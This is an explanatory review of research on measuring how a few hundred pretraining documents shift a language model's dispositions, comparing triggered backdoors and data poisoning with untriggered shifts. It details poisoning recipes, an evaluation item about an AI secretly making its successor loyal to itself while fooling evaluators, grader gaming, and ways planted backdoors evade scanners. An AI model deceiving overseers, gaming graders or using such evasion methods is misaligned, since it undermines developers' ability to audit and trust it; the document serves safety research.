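# Detecting small disposition shifts caused by a few hundred pretraining documents

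## What a disposition shift is and what counts as detecting one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it to do this by running a very large collection of writing through it and adjusting its internal settings. That collection determines much of what the model knows and affects how it tends to behave, such as how readily it flatters a user or how often it deceives one. A disposition is the likelihood that a model behaves in a certain way across ordinary prompts, without any special phrase to trigger the behaviour. A disposition shift is the change in that likelihood caused by adding a set of documents to the training text or removing them, averaged over repeated training runs.

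A disposition shift is hard to detect when very few documents could have caused it. A developer might train a model on several billion documents, three hundred of which are articles about AI systems that deceive their operators. In tests, the trained model sometimes deceives the person giving it instructions, but it might have done so just as often without those articles. Finding out whether they had an effect requires first defining what would count as one.

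### From text to model

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates in its user guidance that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A document is one item in the pretraining data, such as a web page, an academic paper or a file of code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens in 3.87 billion documents, an average of roughly 1,500 tokens, or 1,100 words, per document.

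Training runs in stages. In pretraining, developers start with a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) are random, and adjust them to make the model better at predicting the next token. This stage uses most of the computing power and text. Several of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, were pretrained on 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Midtraining continues this process on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model and 100 billion for Olmo 3. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

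These two stages produce a base model, which can continue a piece of text but has not been trained as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it to be one by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

A model's starting weights and the order of its training documents are random. A seed is the number that fixes these choices for a given run. If a developer trains several models and changes only the seed, the models come out slightly different, and the spread in any measurement across them is the run-to-run variation.

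### Facts, backdoors and dispositions

Documents can teach a model a fact. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital city and Paris. They count it as learned if the model picks Paris from a list of candidates to complete "The capital city of France is". The test has one right answer, and the tester knows what to ask. If all three hundred deception articles mentioned the same fictional laboratory, a tester could quickly check whether the model had learned the laboratory's name.

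Documents can also teach a triggered backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a specific phrase is in the prompt. If each article contained the same nonsense string just before the AI's lie, a model might learn to lie after that string and behave as usual everywhere else. Here too, a tester who knows the string knows which prompts to test.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) study something close to a disposition, which they call the "alignment prior". This is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. They measure it with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' stated goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own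 values while arranging for evaluators to see the opposite. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action.

Such a score records which of two options a model selects, and the model may act differently at work with real tools and a real operator. Every model also has a nonzero score, even if no one has inserted a document, so the tester has to look for a change in the score.

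*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to expect dispositions to differ from facts. The researchers removed text on hazardous biology from pretraining, and the resulting models durably lacked that knowledge. Earlier attempts to make models safer by removing toxic text had been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a propensity such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. If that is right, the three hundred articles would be nudging a tendency that much other text already supports. Nadkarni and colleagues found something similar for gender bias, which they measured by asking models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned particular professions and retrained the models. Across their studies of both bias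 and knowledge, the documents that existing methods identified did not fully account for the models' behaviour.

### The quantity to estimate

Let D be the training text without the deception articles, S the set of three hundred articles, and m a behaviour score, such as the percentage of test questions on which a model chooses to deceive. The disposition shift is then

Δ(S) = E[m(D + S)] − E[m(D)]

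where m(D) is the score of a model trained on D, and E is the average over seeds. In words: the expected score with the articles, minus the expected score without them.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the same difference and call it "mean influence". They treat training as sampling from a probability distribution over finished models, which the dataset and training recipe together determine. Each run draws one model from that distribution. A developer who trains once with the articles and once without has a single draw from each of two distributions, so the gap between the two scores reflects both the effect of the articles and random variation between runs.

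Comparing a single run trained with the articles to a single run trained without them can be badly misleading. Suppose that models trained without the articles deceive on 20% of questions on average, that the articles raise the average to 20.5%, and that individual runs commonly differ from their average by two percentage points. One pair of runs might score 21.3% without the articles and 19.1% with them, so the articles would appear to reduce deception. Another pair might score 18.5% without them and 22.4% with them, which would make the effect look nearly eight times its true size.

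Asking each model more questions does not solve the problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of that model's score. Tice and colleagues put each question in eight formats, using four wordings and both answer orders, and calculated their error bars from the differences between formats. Those bars show how much a score depends on the phrasing of the test, but not how much it would change if someone trained the model again.

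Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put the limit in a formula. Write f for the score that a training run actually produces, and f̂ for a prediction of that score from the training data alone. The average squared error of the prediction has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can shrink the first part. The second is the variance between runs, which no prediction based only on the data can reduce. So even a developer who knew Δ(S) exactly could not tell from that alone whether the articles had made one particular model more deceptive. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed and every other source of randomness, then ask how that specific model would have turned out on different data. This question has a definite answer, but only for that seed. Averaging such answers over many seeds leads back to Δ(S).

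The average also isn't always what matters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a small regression example in which removing one data point barely changes the average prediction but makes the predictions far more scattered. Something similar could happen with dispositions. If the articles made one run in twenty badly deceptive and the other nineteen slightly more honest, Δ(S) could be near zero even though the developer had good reason to worry. Δ(S) is still the natural first target, because estimating an average takes fewer runs than estimating the shape of a distribution.

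Detecting a disposition shift means showing, from a limited number of runs, that Δ(S) differs from zero by more than run-to-run variation would readily produce. The articles need not be the only cause of the model's deception, or even a major one. Nadkarni and colleagues adopt a definition from the causality literature that counts any measurable change after a controlled intervention as a causal effect, however partial. Failure to detect a shift is informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect a shift of the size that matters. Any claim also has to name the stage at which the tester measured the model, because Tice and colleagues found that the effects of text about AI weakened during post-training but did not vanish.

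### Forward and backward questions

One can ask about the articles in two directions. The forward question is whether adding S changes behaviour. A researcher can answer it by choosing S, training models with and without it, and comparing their scores. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a version that needs less compute, for models whose developers have released the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researcher goes back to a checkpoint, alters the relevant documents in the batch of text that came next, repeats that stretch of training, and compares the new checkpoint with the original.

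Repeated training runs are expensive even for smaller models. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which they price at $2.75 million. Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models each took some 20,000 processor-hours, or about $40,000 at the same hourly rate. Ten such runs with the articles and ten without would cost about $800,000.

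The backward question is which documents caused an observed behaviour, such as a model deceiving its operator in a test. In principle, the forward experiment could answer this too, by removing each document in turn and retraining to measure its leave-one-out effect, but that is infeasible for billions of documents. *LoRIF* (2026) measured this effect for 50 text sequences in a training set of only 1,024. With 50 seeds, that took 2,550 training runs.

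Attribution methods try to avoid the retraining by estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were absent or weighted differently. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the field this way. Many methods compute an influence score for each document from gradients, which training also uses to adjust the model's parameters. The query is the output whose origin the researcher wants to trace.

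An influence score predicts what retraining would show, and it can be wrong. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that researchers should distinguish the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it, because practical influence calculations can measure something other than the effect of leaving a document out.

The two questions can also have answers that seem to conflict. If the three hundred articles resemble one another, every leave-one-out effect may be close to zero, because the model can still learn the same thing from the other 299. The set as a whole might still have an effect. A forward experiment on the whole set would detect that effect, but only if someone already suspected those articles.

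### Why a few hundred documents matter

Developers already filter pretraining text, but filters miss things. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that sends any document with at least two blocklist terms to a classifier, a small model that judges whether the content is really hazardous. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their stricter version, which skips the classifier and drops everything the blocklist catches, discarded 8.42% of pretraining documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical text. Their best classifier for single tokens disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. Their classifier for whole documents reached an F1 score, which reflects both missed documents and false alarms, of 0.941 out of 1.

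*DETER* (2026) points out that documents a filter misses go into training like any others, but it doesn't measure the effects of classifier errors. In a related experiment, Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their classifier's labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that get through.

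These results concern knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest also using the technique to filter out stories of misaligned AI, and they expect their findings to carry over, but they did not test this. A filter that catches 97% of 10,000 deception articles misses 300. Catching more of those would require a stricter filter, which would also remove more harmless text. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used against writing about AI already flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. Whether a stricter filter is worthwhile depends on how much the remaining 300 articles can shift the model's disposition.

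Three hundred documents of 1,500 tokens each contain 450,000 tokens, or 0.000045% of a trillion-token corpus. Their share would be about a sixth of that in Olmo 3's pretraining text, but 0.00045% in its much smaller midtraining text, so the number of documents means little without the training stage. Tice and colleagues shifted their models' behaviour with synthetic documents about AI that made up about 1% of all tokens. They used 5 billion of these tokens in pretraining alone, some 11,000 times as many as the three hundred documents contain. Assuming that effects shrink in proportion to the dose, a ten-point change in a behaviour score at their dose would shrink to less than a thousandth of a point, which no affordable experiment would detect. That assumption is a poor one for triggered backdoors, which experimenters have planted with about 250 documents.

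## Why a triggered backdoor is easier to measure than a disposition

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a triggered backdoor with 250 documents (420,000 tokens), slightly less text than the three hundred deception articles would contain. The backdoor worked in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and its effect was obvious in their output. The same amount of text could shift a disposition without an affordable experiment detecting the change. This may be partly because documents change a disposition less, but much of the difference comes from how an experimenter can measure a backdoor and a disposition.

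### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on this kind of attack, known as data poisoning, assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more documents to reach that percentage, and larger models would seem harder to attack. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

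The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended as the best use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training text for each of these eight combinations, and repeated every setting with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

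Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, a short made-up tag, and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the tag appeared and then produce gibberish. To test this, the researchers took the openings of 300 texts held out of training and had each model continue them with and without the tag at the end. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how hard each token of a text is to predict, so it is low for fluent prose and very high for random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the tag raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

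The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The backdoor was about equally strong in both, even though the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. It also took hold at a similar stage of training across model sizes, especially with 500 documents.

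Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a more specific one, in which a model switches from English to German after a phrase of three Latin words. Training from scratch again would have cost too much, so they started from a checkpoint halfway through the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They continued training it on data that included poisoned samples, in which the 300 tokens after the phrase were in German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many went into a batch and how often a poisoned batch came up. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

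The model needed somewhat more poisoned samples in total when many of them sat in the same batch, perhaps because learning depends on how many separate weight updates include the poison. The stage of training mattered little. The researchers held the learning rate (the size of each weight update) constant and found that four fully poisoned batches were enough at checkpoints from early, midway and late in Pythia's training.

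After at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text, the German backdoor made the models switch language less often. How quickly the effect faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned samples, but they had only three cases to compare and drew no rule from them. As a stand-in for safety training, they also fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which brought the switching rate close to zero. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training, so the 250-document figure applies to base models.

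### What makes the signal strong

Souly and colleagues chose the trigger themselves, so they knew exactly which prompts to test, and each of their 300 prompts was a full test of the behaviour. Someone testing for deception has to guess which situations would bring it out, and the articles might raise deception in conversations about money but not in the situations the test covers. The experiments on Pythia show how much the exact prompt matters. The poisoned models switched to German after the right phrase, but mostly stayed in English after a similar-looking one and stayed in English when there was no phrase.

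A triggered backdoor is also easier to measure because the behaviour almost never occurs without the trigger. Models rarely produce gibberish or switch languages on their own, and the researchers chose these behaviours partly for that reason. For the Pythia tests, they would ideally have used a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. But a base model already tends to continue a harmful prompt with harmful text, so they could not have measured that backdoor until each model had gone through safety training. Deception and flattery pose the same problem, because a base model already does some of both.

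*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a low starting rate makes a small effect easier to detect. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then gave them full post-training as assistants that write terminal commands. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to one malicious command. Models trained without the poison never issued that command. One 4-billion-parameter model, trained with 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, issued it at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, and on none of the same tasks without the trigger.

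Fourteen cases against none are hard to attribute to chance. Suppose instead that the behaviour were deception, and that the documents raised its rate from 20% to 21.4% of questions. With 1,000 questions per model, chance in the answers alone would give the difference between two models a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. That is larger than the 1.4-point effect, even before run-to-run variation. The backdoor is easier to detect because its measured starting rate is zero.

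The rest of the corpus may also explain part of the difference, though this is less certain. A made-up trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so they are the only evidence about what should follow it. Additional clean text does not contradict them, which would explain why 20 times as much of it made no difference. An article about a deceptive AI system, however, is one of many texts about how AI systems and people behave. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.3% of their own data. If it flagged the same share of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, and only one in a hundred of the flagged documents had any bearing on deception, there would still be about 3.6 million such documents, compared with the three hundred.

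Several experiments have tested whether rarer words make better triggers. In *BFClass* (2021), Li, Mekala and colleagues planted backdoors in a small language model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. For trigger words ranging from rare to common, they looked for the smallest share of poisoned reviews that would make the trigger work at least 90% of the time. That share rose almost linearly with the share of all reviews that contained the word. Their fitted lower bound works out to about nine more poisoned reviews for every hundred ordinary reviews containing the word. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports a similar pattern among near-synonyms, with "vigorous" making a better trigger than the more common "strong". In *BadNL* (2020), rare words had only a slight advantage because nearly every trigger already worked almost perfectly.

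Other results fit less well. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports that most triggers kept working no matter how often they appeared in later, clean fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues found that a very rare string was the weaker of their two triggers. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the finished 4-billion-parameter models issued the malicious command on 10.5% of prompts with the rare string and 92.7% of prompts with the other trigger, a file path containing a company's name. The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, but it does show that a rare phrase doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor.

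Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. An ordinary copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

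In the first set of lists, the name and the task always occur together, so nothing in the data separates them. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the better predictor of German. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model, where L is the share of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull back towards the original model, with a much smaller than c. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays close to zero however many poisoned examples there are. If they are the same kind, L rises as more of them are added. The researchers offer this as a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain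 why a very large number of poisoned examples can sometimes work without clean data.

Their experiments tested fine-tuning, not pretraining, but they show that the right kind of clean text can concentrate a trait on its trigger instead of simply diluting the effect. That would make a triggered backdoor easier to measure, but it wouldn't help anyone detect the trait on ordinary prompts. For dispositions, the argument about competing text remains an inference, because none of these studies held the inserted documents fixed while varying how much other pretraining text bears on the same general tendency.

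### The same model as its own control

A triggered backdoor is easier to measure mainly because each model can serve as its own control. Souly and colleagues tested each model with and without the trigger, so both measurements came from the same weights. If one seed happened to produce a model that wrote slightly odd prose, the oddity would appear in both conditions, and subtracting one score from the other would remove it.

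A little notation makes the point exact. Let b_s be the score on ordinary prompts of a model trained with seed s, and let t_s be what the trigger adds to it. The comparison within that model gives

(b_s + t_s) − b_s = t_s

A disposition offers no phrase to leave out. The experimenter has to compare a model trained with the articles, using seed s, to another model trained without them, using seed r. If b now stands for the score that each seed would give without the articles, and d_s for what the articles add in that run, the comparison gives

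(b_s + d_s) − b_r = d_s + (b_s − b_r)

The last bracket is run-to-run variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the bracket's standard deviation is about 2.8 points. The number of runs an experimenter needs depends mainly on this spread.

This cancellation is arithmetic and doesn't depend on how language models learn. How much it helps depends on the behaviour. Perplexity varies from text to text and from model to model, so subtracting the control removes much of that variation. The malicious command that Hu and colleagues planted almost never appeared without the trigger, so there was almost no variation to remove.

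Some variation remains after the subtraction because t_s differs between seeds. Hu and colleagues trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same recipe, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text and the company name in a file path as the trigger. After post-training, the rate at which the models issued the malicious command ranged from 24% to 84% of the prompts. Testing any one of these models would have shown that it had a backdoor, but would have given a poor estimate of how strong a backdoor the documents produce on average. Δ(S) measures the corresponding average effect for a disposition.

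Comparing one model's behavior with and without the trigger also doesn't establish that the documents caused the difference, because a strange tag might disturb even a model that had never trained on it. Ruling this out takes at least one model without the backdoor. Hu and colleagues gave prompts with the trigger to clean models and got no malicious commands. In the gibberish experiment, the models trained with 100 documents served much the same purpose, since the tag alone did not make them produce gibberish. An experimenter therefore needs a second model even for a backdoor, but only to confirm that a very large effect is absent, and ordinary run-to-run variation hardly interferes with that.

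This method can also work for complex behaviours. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of an assistant gaming the criterion that would be used to grade it, whose system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) was that only passing the grading script mattered. They mixed these with clean examples that had an ordinary system prompt. When a fifth of the examples were of the first kind, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions peaked at 15.7% under the grading prompt and was 4.5% under the ordinary one. The original model's rate under the grading prompt was 4.3%. A disposition test would look for this sort of broad misconduct, and the researchers could measure it within a single model because the prompt switched it on and off. A disposition is hard to measure because no prompt switches it off, not simply because it is broad.

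### Why 250 is not a number for dispositions

The constant-number result holds for the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, which they describe as "a narrow subset of backdoors". They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. The result does not establish how many documents it takes to shift a disposition, or whether that number would stay constant as the corpus grows.

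Dispositions may follow a different rule. If competing text weakens a disposition shift, the number of documents needed should rise with the size of the corpus, because a larger corpus contains more competing text. Theoretical work on backdoors suggests the same contrast. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) argues that a single poisoned sample can be enough in some simple models. It also discusses earlier proofs about linear classifiers whose ordinary data leave some directions of the input space unused. A trigger could use one of these directions without overlapping with ordinary data, whereas a disposition concerns ordinary prompts, which those data do cover. However, this is an analogy from much simpler models and can't be used to estimate how many documents a disposition shift requires.

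Even for triggered backdoors, the number of poisoned examples needed varies with the training settings. Souly and colleagues again found that the amount of clean data mattered little in fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch language after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But when the researchers changed the learning rate, the number needed for an 80% success rate ranged from 20 to 90.

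For a more complicated behaviour, 250 documents were not enough. Hu and colleagues tried that dose at all three of their model sizes, though with only one of the two triggers at the largest, and found no malicious commands after post-training. At the largest size, a model trained with 2,500 documents issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, and one trained with 50,000 did so on 0.8%. These were single runs, and the researchers attribute the lower rate at the higher dose to noise between seeds. They also measured their models after post-training, whereas the 250-document result comes from base models, so the complexity of the behaviour is not the only difference between the two studies. Still, 250 documents is clearly not a universal threshold for backdoors. Dispositions are different enough that the number of documents needed to shift one has to be estimated from experiments that measure conduct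 without a trigger.

### When the observer does not know the phrase

These advantages depend on knowing the trigger, which an auditor who receives only the finished model does not. On standard benchmarks, the backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original. The assistants that Hu and colleagues built never issued the malicious command in a standard test of terminal tasks. An auditor could run many such tests without finding the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

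A disposition is much easier to notice than a triggered backdoor. Anyone who asks suitable questions can find out how often a model deceives, and ordinary users may find out without trying. But it is hard to tell how much of that deception comes from three hundred particular articles.

Whether a backdoor or a disposition shift is harder to detect depends on what the observer knows and wants to find out. A researcher who had planted both could confirm the backdoor in an afternoon but might never confirm the disposition shift. A user who knew of neither would be far more likely to encounter deception caused by the disposition shift than to trigger the backdoor.

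Some behaviours fall between a triggered backdoor and a disposition. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes backdoor-like misconduct whose trigger the model learned incidentally from its training data. According to Clarke and colleagues, common safety measures can suppress this misconduct on ordinary prompts while leaving it in place on prompts that resemble the training context. An auditor who tested such a model only on ordinary prompts would correctly record no disposition shift, as defined here, but would miss a serious problem.

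### Poisoning tied to a task

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied another intermediate case, in which a kind of task, rather than a special phrase, triggers the planted behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that had already been post-trained, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples from one further task (writing a short verse, writing a long narrative or continuing a dialogue). In some models, the planted content in the poisoned answers was always the same name, place, animal or year. In others it was a fixed sentence, and in others it varied within a category, such as the countries of Central America. They made 108 poisoned models this way, and another 108 from a model in the Qwen family.

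They then ran an existing scanner designed to reconstruct unknown triggers. It prompts a model in many different ways, collects strings that recur in the output, and checks whether placing any of them before a prompt changes the model's behaviour. It found the trigger in two of the four models that had an explicit one, but missed it in the other two, even though their triggers worked every time. It flagged none of the 18 task-poisoned models it was run on, and their scores were no higher than those of clean models. The scanner did extract fragments of the planted content from all 18, but these models had no trigger phrase for it to find.

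The tool failed on the task-poisoned models for the expected reason, but it also succeeded on only two of the four models with real triggers. Four models are too few to estimate a success rate, though they do show that an auditor with a purpose-built scanner can still miss a perfectly reliable backdoor.

Sun and colleagues had more success by comparing each fine-tuned model with the original model it came from. Their method has two stages:

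- It gives both models the same prompts from 141 candidate tasks and measures how much their predictions for the next token differ. The three tasks with the largest differences go on to the next stage.
- It collects up to 90 answers per task from each model and looks for a word or short phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

The method identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of the 108 poisoned Qwen models. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Stronger poisoning was easier to detect. In 53 of the poisoned Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task, and the method identified the correct task for 45 of these. It did so for only 11 of the 55 more weakly poisoned Llama models.

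Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the researchers used the same 60% threshold to define a strong attack and to flag a suspicious string. The first stage gives more independent evidence, since it compares predictions and doesn't look for repeated content. It ranked the right task among its top three for 49 of the 53 strong cases and 24 of the 55 weak ones. It did so for 18 of the 36 models with 10 poisoned examples and 30 of the 36 with 50.

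The method kept false alarms down mainly by comparing each model with the original. When the researchers dropped this comparison from the second stage and gave the method the correct task, it caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also flagged clean models in 96 of 430 tests. Even with the comparison, a difference between the two models doesn't prove poisoning, because any fine-tuning changes a model and the comparison detects those changes too. In three cases the researchers also fine-tuned a model on the same instructions with the original, unpoisoned answers. In one of the three, the task ranked just as high in the clean model as in the poisoned one.

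These results come from much more favourable conditions than those of the three hundred articles. The poisoned examples made up between 1% and 4.8% of the fine-tuning set, thousands of times the share that 250 documents had in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The auditor also needed a list of candidate tasks that included the right one. When the researchers removed the right task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

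The second stage also relies on repeated wording. With the correct task supplied, it caught 25 of 36 models with a planted sentence and 22 of 36 with a fixed name, place, animal or year, but only 17 of 36 where the content varied within a category. In a separate test, an attack that rotated among five aliases for the same target kept its success rate above 60% and escaped detection because no single alias appeared often enough. The outputs of a model with a greater readiness to deceive would vary far more than five aliases do, and might never repeat a sentence.

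Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original has another advantage. The fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so the two share any quirks from the original's training run, and these largely cancel in the comparison. A model pretrained on the three hundred articles has no such original, and the closest substitute is a second model pretrained without them.

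## Measured shifts in preference and conduct without a trigger

Several research groups have added text to a model's training data and then tested the model on prompts with no trigger phrase. Most of them measured something narrower than a readiness to deceive, such as which of two carmakers a model favours. They added between a few thousand and several billion tokens, but the amount was a poor predictor of the size of the effect.

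### Preferences between named rivals

In an early experiment of this kind, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They tried four kinds of poisoning, three of which relied on a trigger. For the fourth, belief manipulation, they wrote dialogues in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the same side. Fifty of the comparisons were between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other fifty were factual, and the assistant always gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is higher than Mount Everest.

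These dialogues made up 0.1% of the training text, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 backdoor documents. The researchers then post-trained each model with fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested each model on questions held back from training, checking whether it gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring HP or to the same sentence with the names swapped. Poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, on both products and facts.

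A planted preference could survive post-training without any trigger, but the dose was far larger than a few hundred documents could supply. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only on a backdoor that produces gibberish when triggered. They appear to have trained one model for each combination of poisoning setting and model size, because they planned to release 105 checkpoints, which equals seven poisoning settings times five model sizes times three training stages.

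### A dose close to that of 250 documents

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used the same kind of test at much smaller doses. They reused three of the product pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote short questions with answers that always favoured the first name, citing reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They then pretrained models of five sizes on web text, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned model's training data included the questions and answers for one pair, which made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

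The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens, so its lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 backdoor documents, but the text was very different. Passages like these average 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so the dose was roughly 10,000 passages. The researchers used only 40 distinct passages per pair, so the model trained on each one about 260 times. By contrast, 300 articles about deceptive AI would share a theme but not their wording.

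The table shows how much each dose raised the preference for the planted side, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size. The first number in each cell is for the base model and the second is for the same model after fine-tuning.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens inserted at 0.001% | Shift at 0.001% | Shift at 0.01% | Shift at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
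| 150 million | 60,000 | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, the largest base model scored 63.7%, compared with 52.5% for its clean counterpart. Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on ordinary chat and safety examples without any of the planted text, and the gap shrank from 11.2 points to 2.3.

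The meaning of an 11.2-point shift depends on how the researchers calculated the score. For each test question, they compared the model's probabilities for two completions that were identical except for swapped names, and they averaged the outcomes over 20 held-out questions per pair. If they had counted which completion won, the average over three pairs would always be a multiple of 1.67 points. Figures such as 63.7% are not, so the score is probably an average of probabilities, and one caption calls it a "preference probability". If so, a small change in probability on every question could produce the shift without changing many of the model's choices. The held-out questions may also have been close to the trained ones. The main text counts 60 passages per pair, but an appendix describes 20 content variants that each fit three formats.

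The researchers do not mention repeated seeds in their description of the experiment. Each figure in the table averages three poisoned models, one per product pair, which smooths out some run-to-run variation but gives no measure of it. The results after fine-tuning hint at its size. At 1.3 billion parameters, doses spanning a factor of a hundred left gaps of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, with no consistent relation to dose. When the researchers removed the dialogue labels from the passages, the gap at the highest dose was −0.3. Differences of two or three points are therefore too small to interpret individually. All fifteen gaps after fine-tuning are positive, which suggests that some of the effect survived. But the three gaps at each size are measured against the same clean score, so an unusually low clean score would inflate all three. Repeating the runs would help and would take fairly little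 compute, since a run at the largest size took about nine hours on four nodes of H100 processors.

The 11.2-point shift in the base model is more convincing because the 709-million-parameter model shifted by almost the same amount at the same share of tokens, and larger doses produced larger shifts at every size. Some of the drop after fine-tuning may come from the test format, because Graf and colleagues tested the base models in the format of the planted passages and the fine-tuned models in a chat format.

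A preference between two companies is also an easier target than deception because the company names, somewhat like a trigger, indicate the prompts on which the effect should appear.

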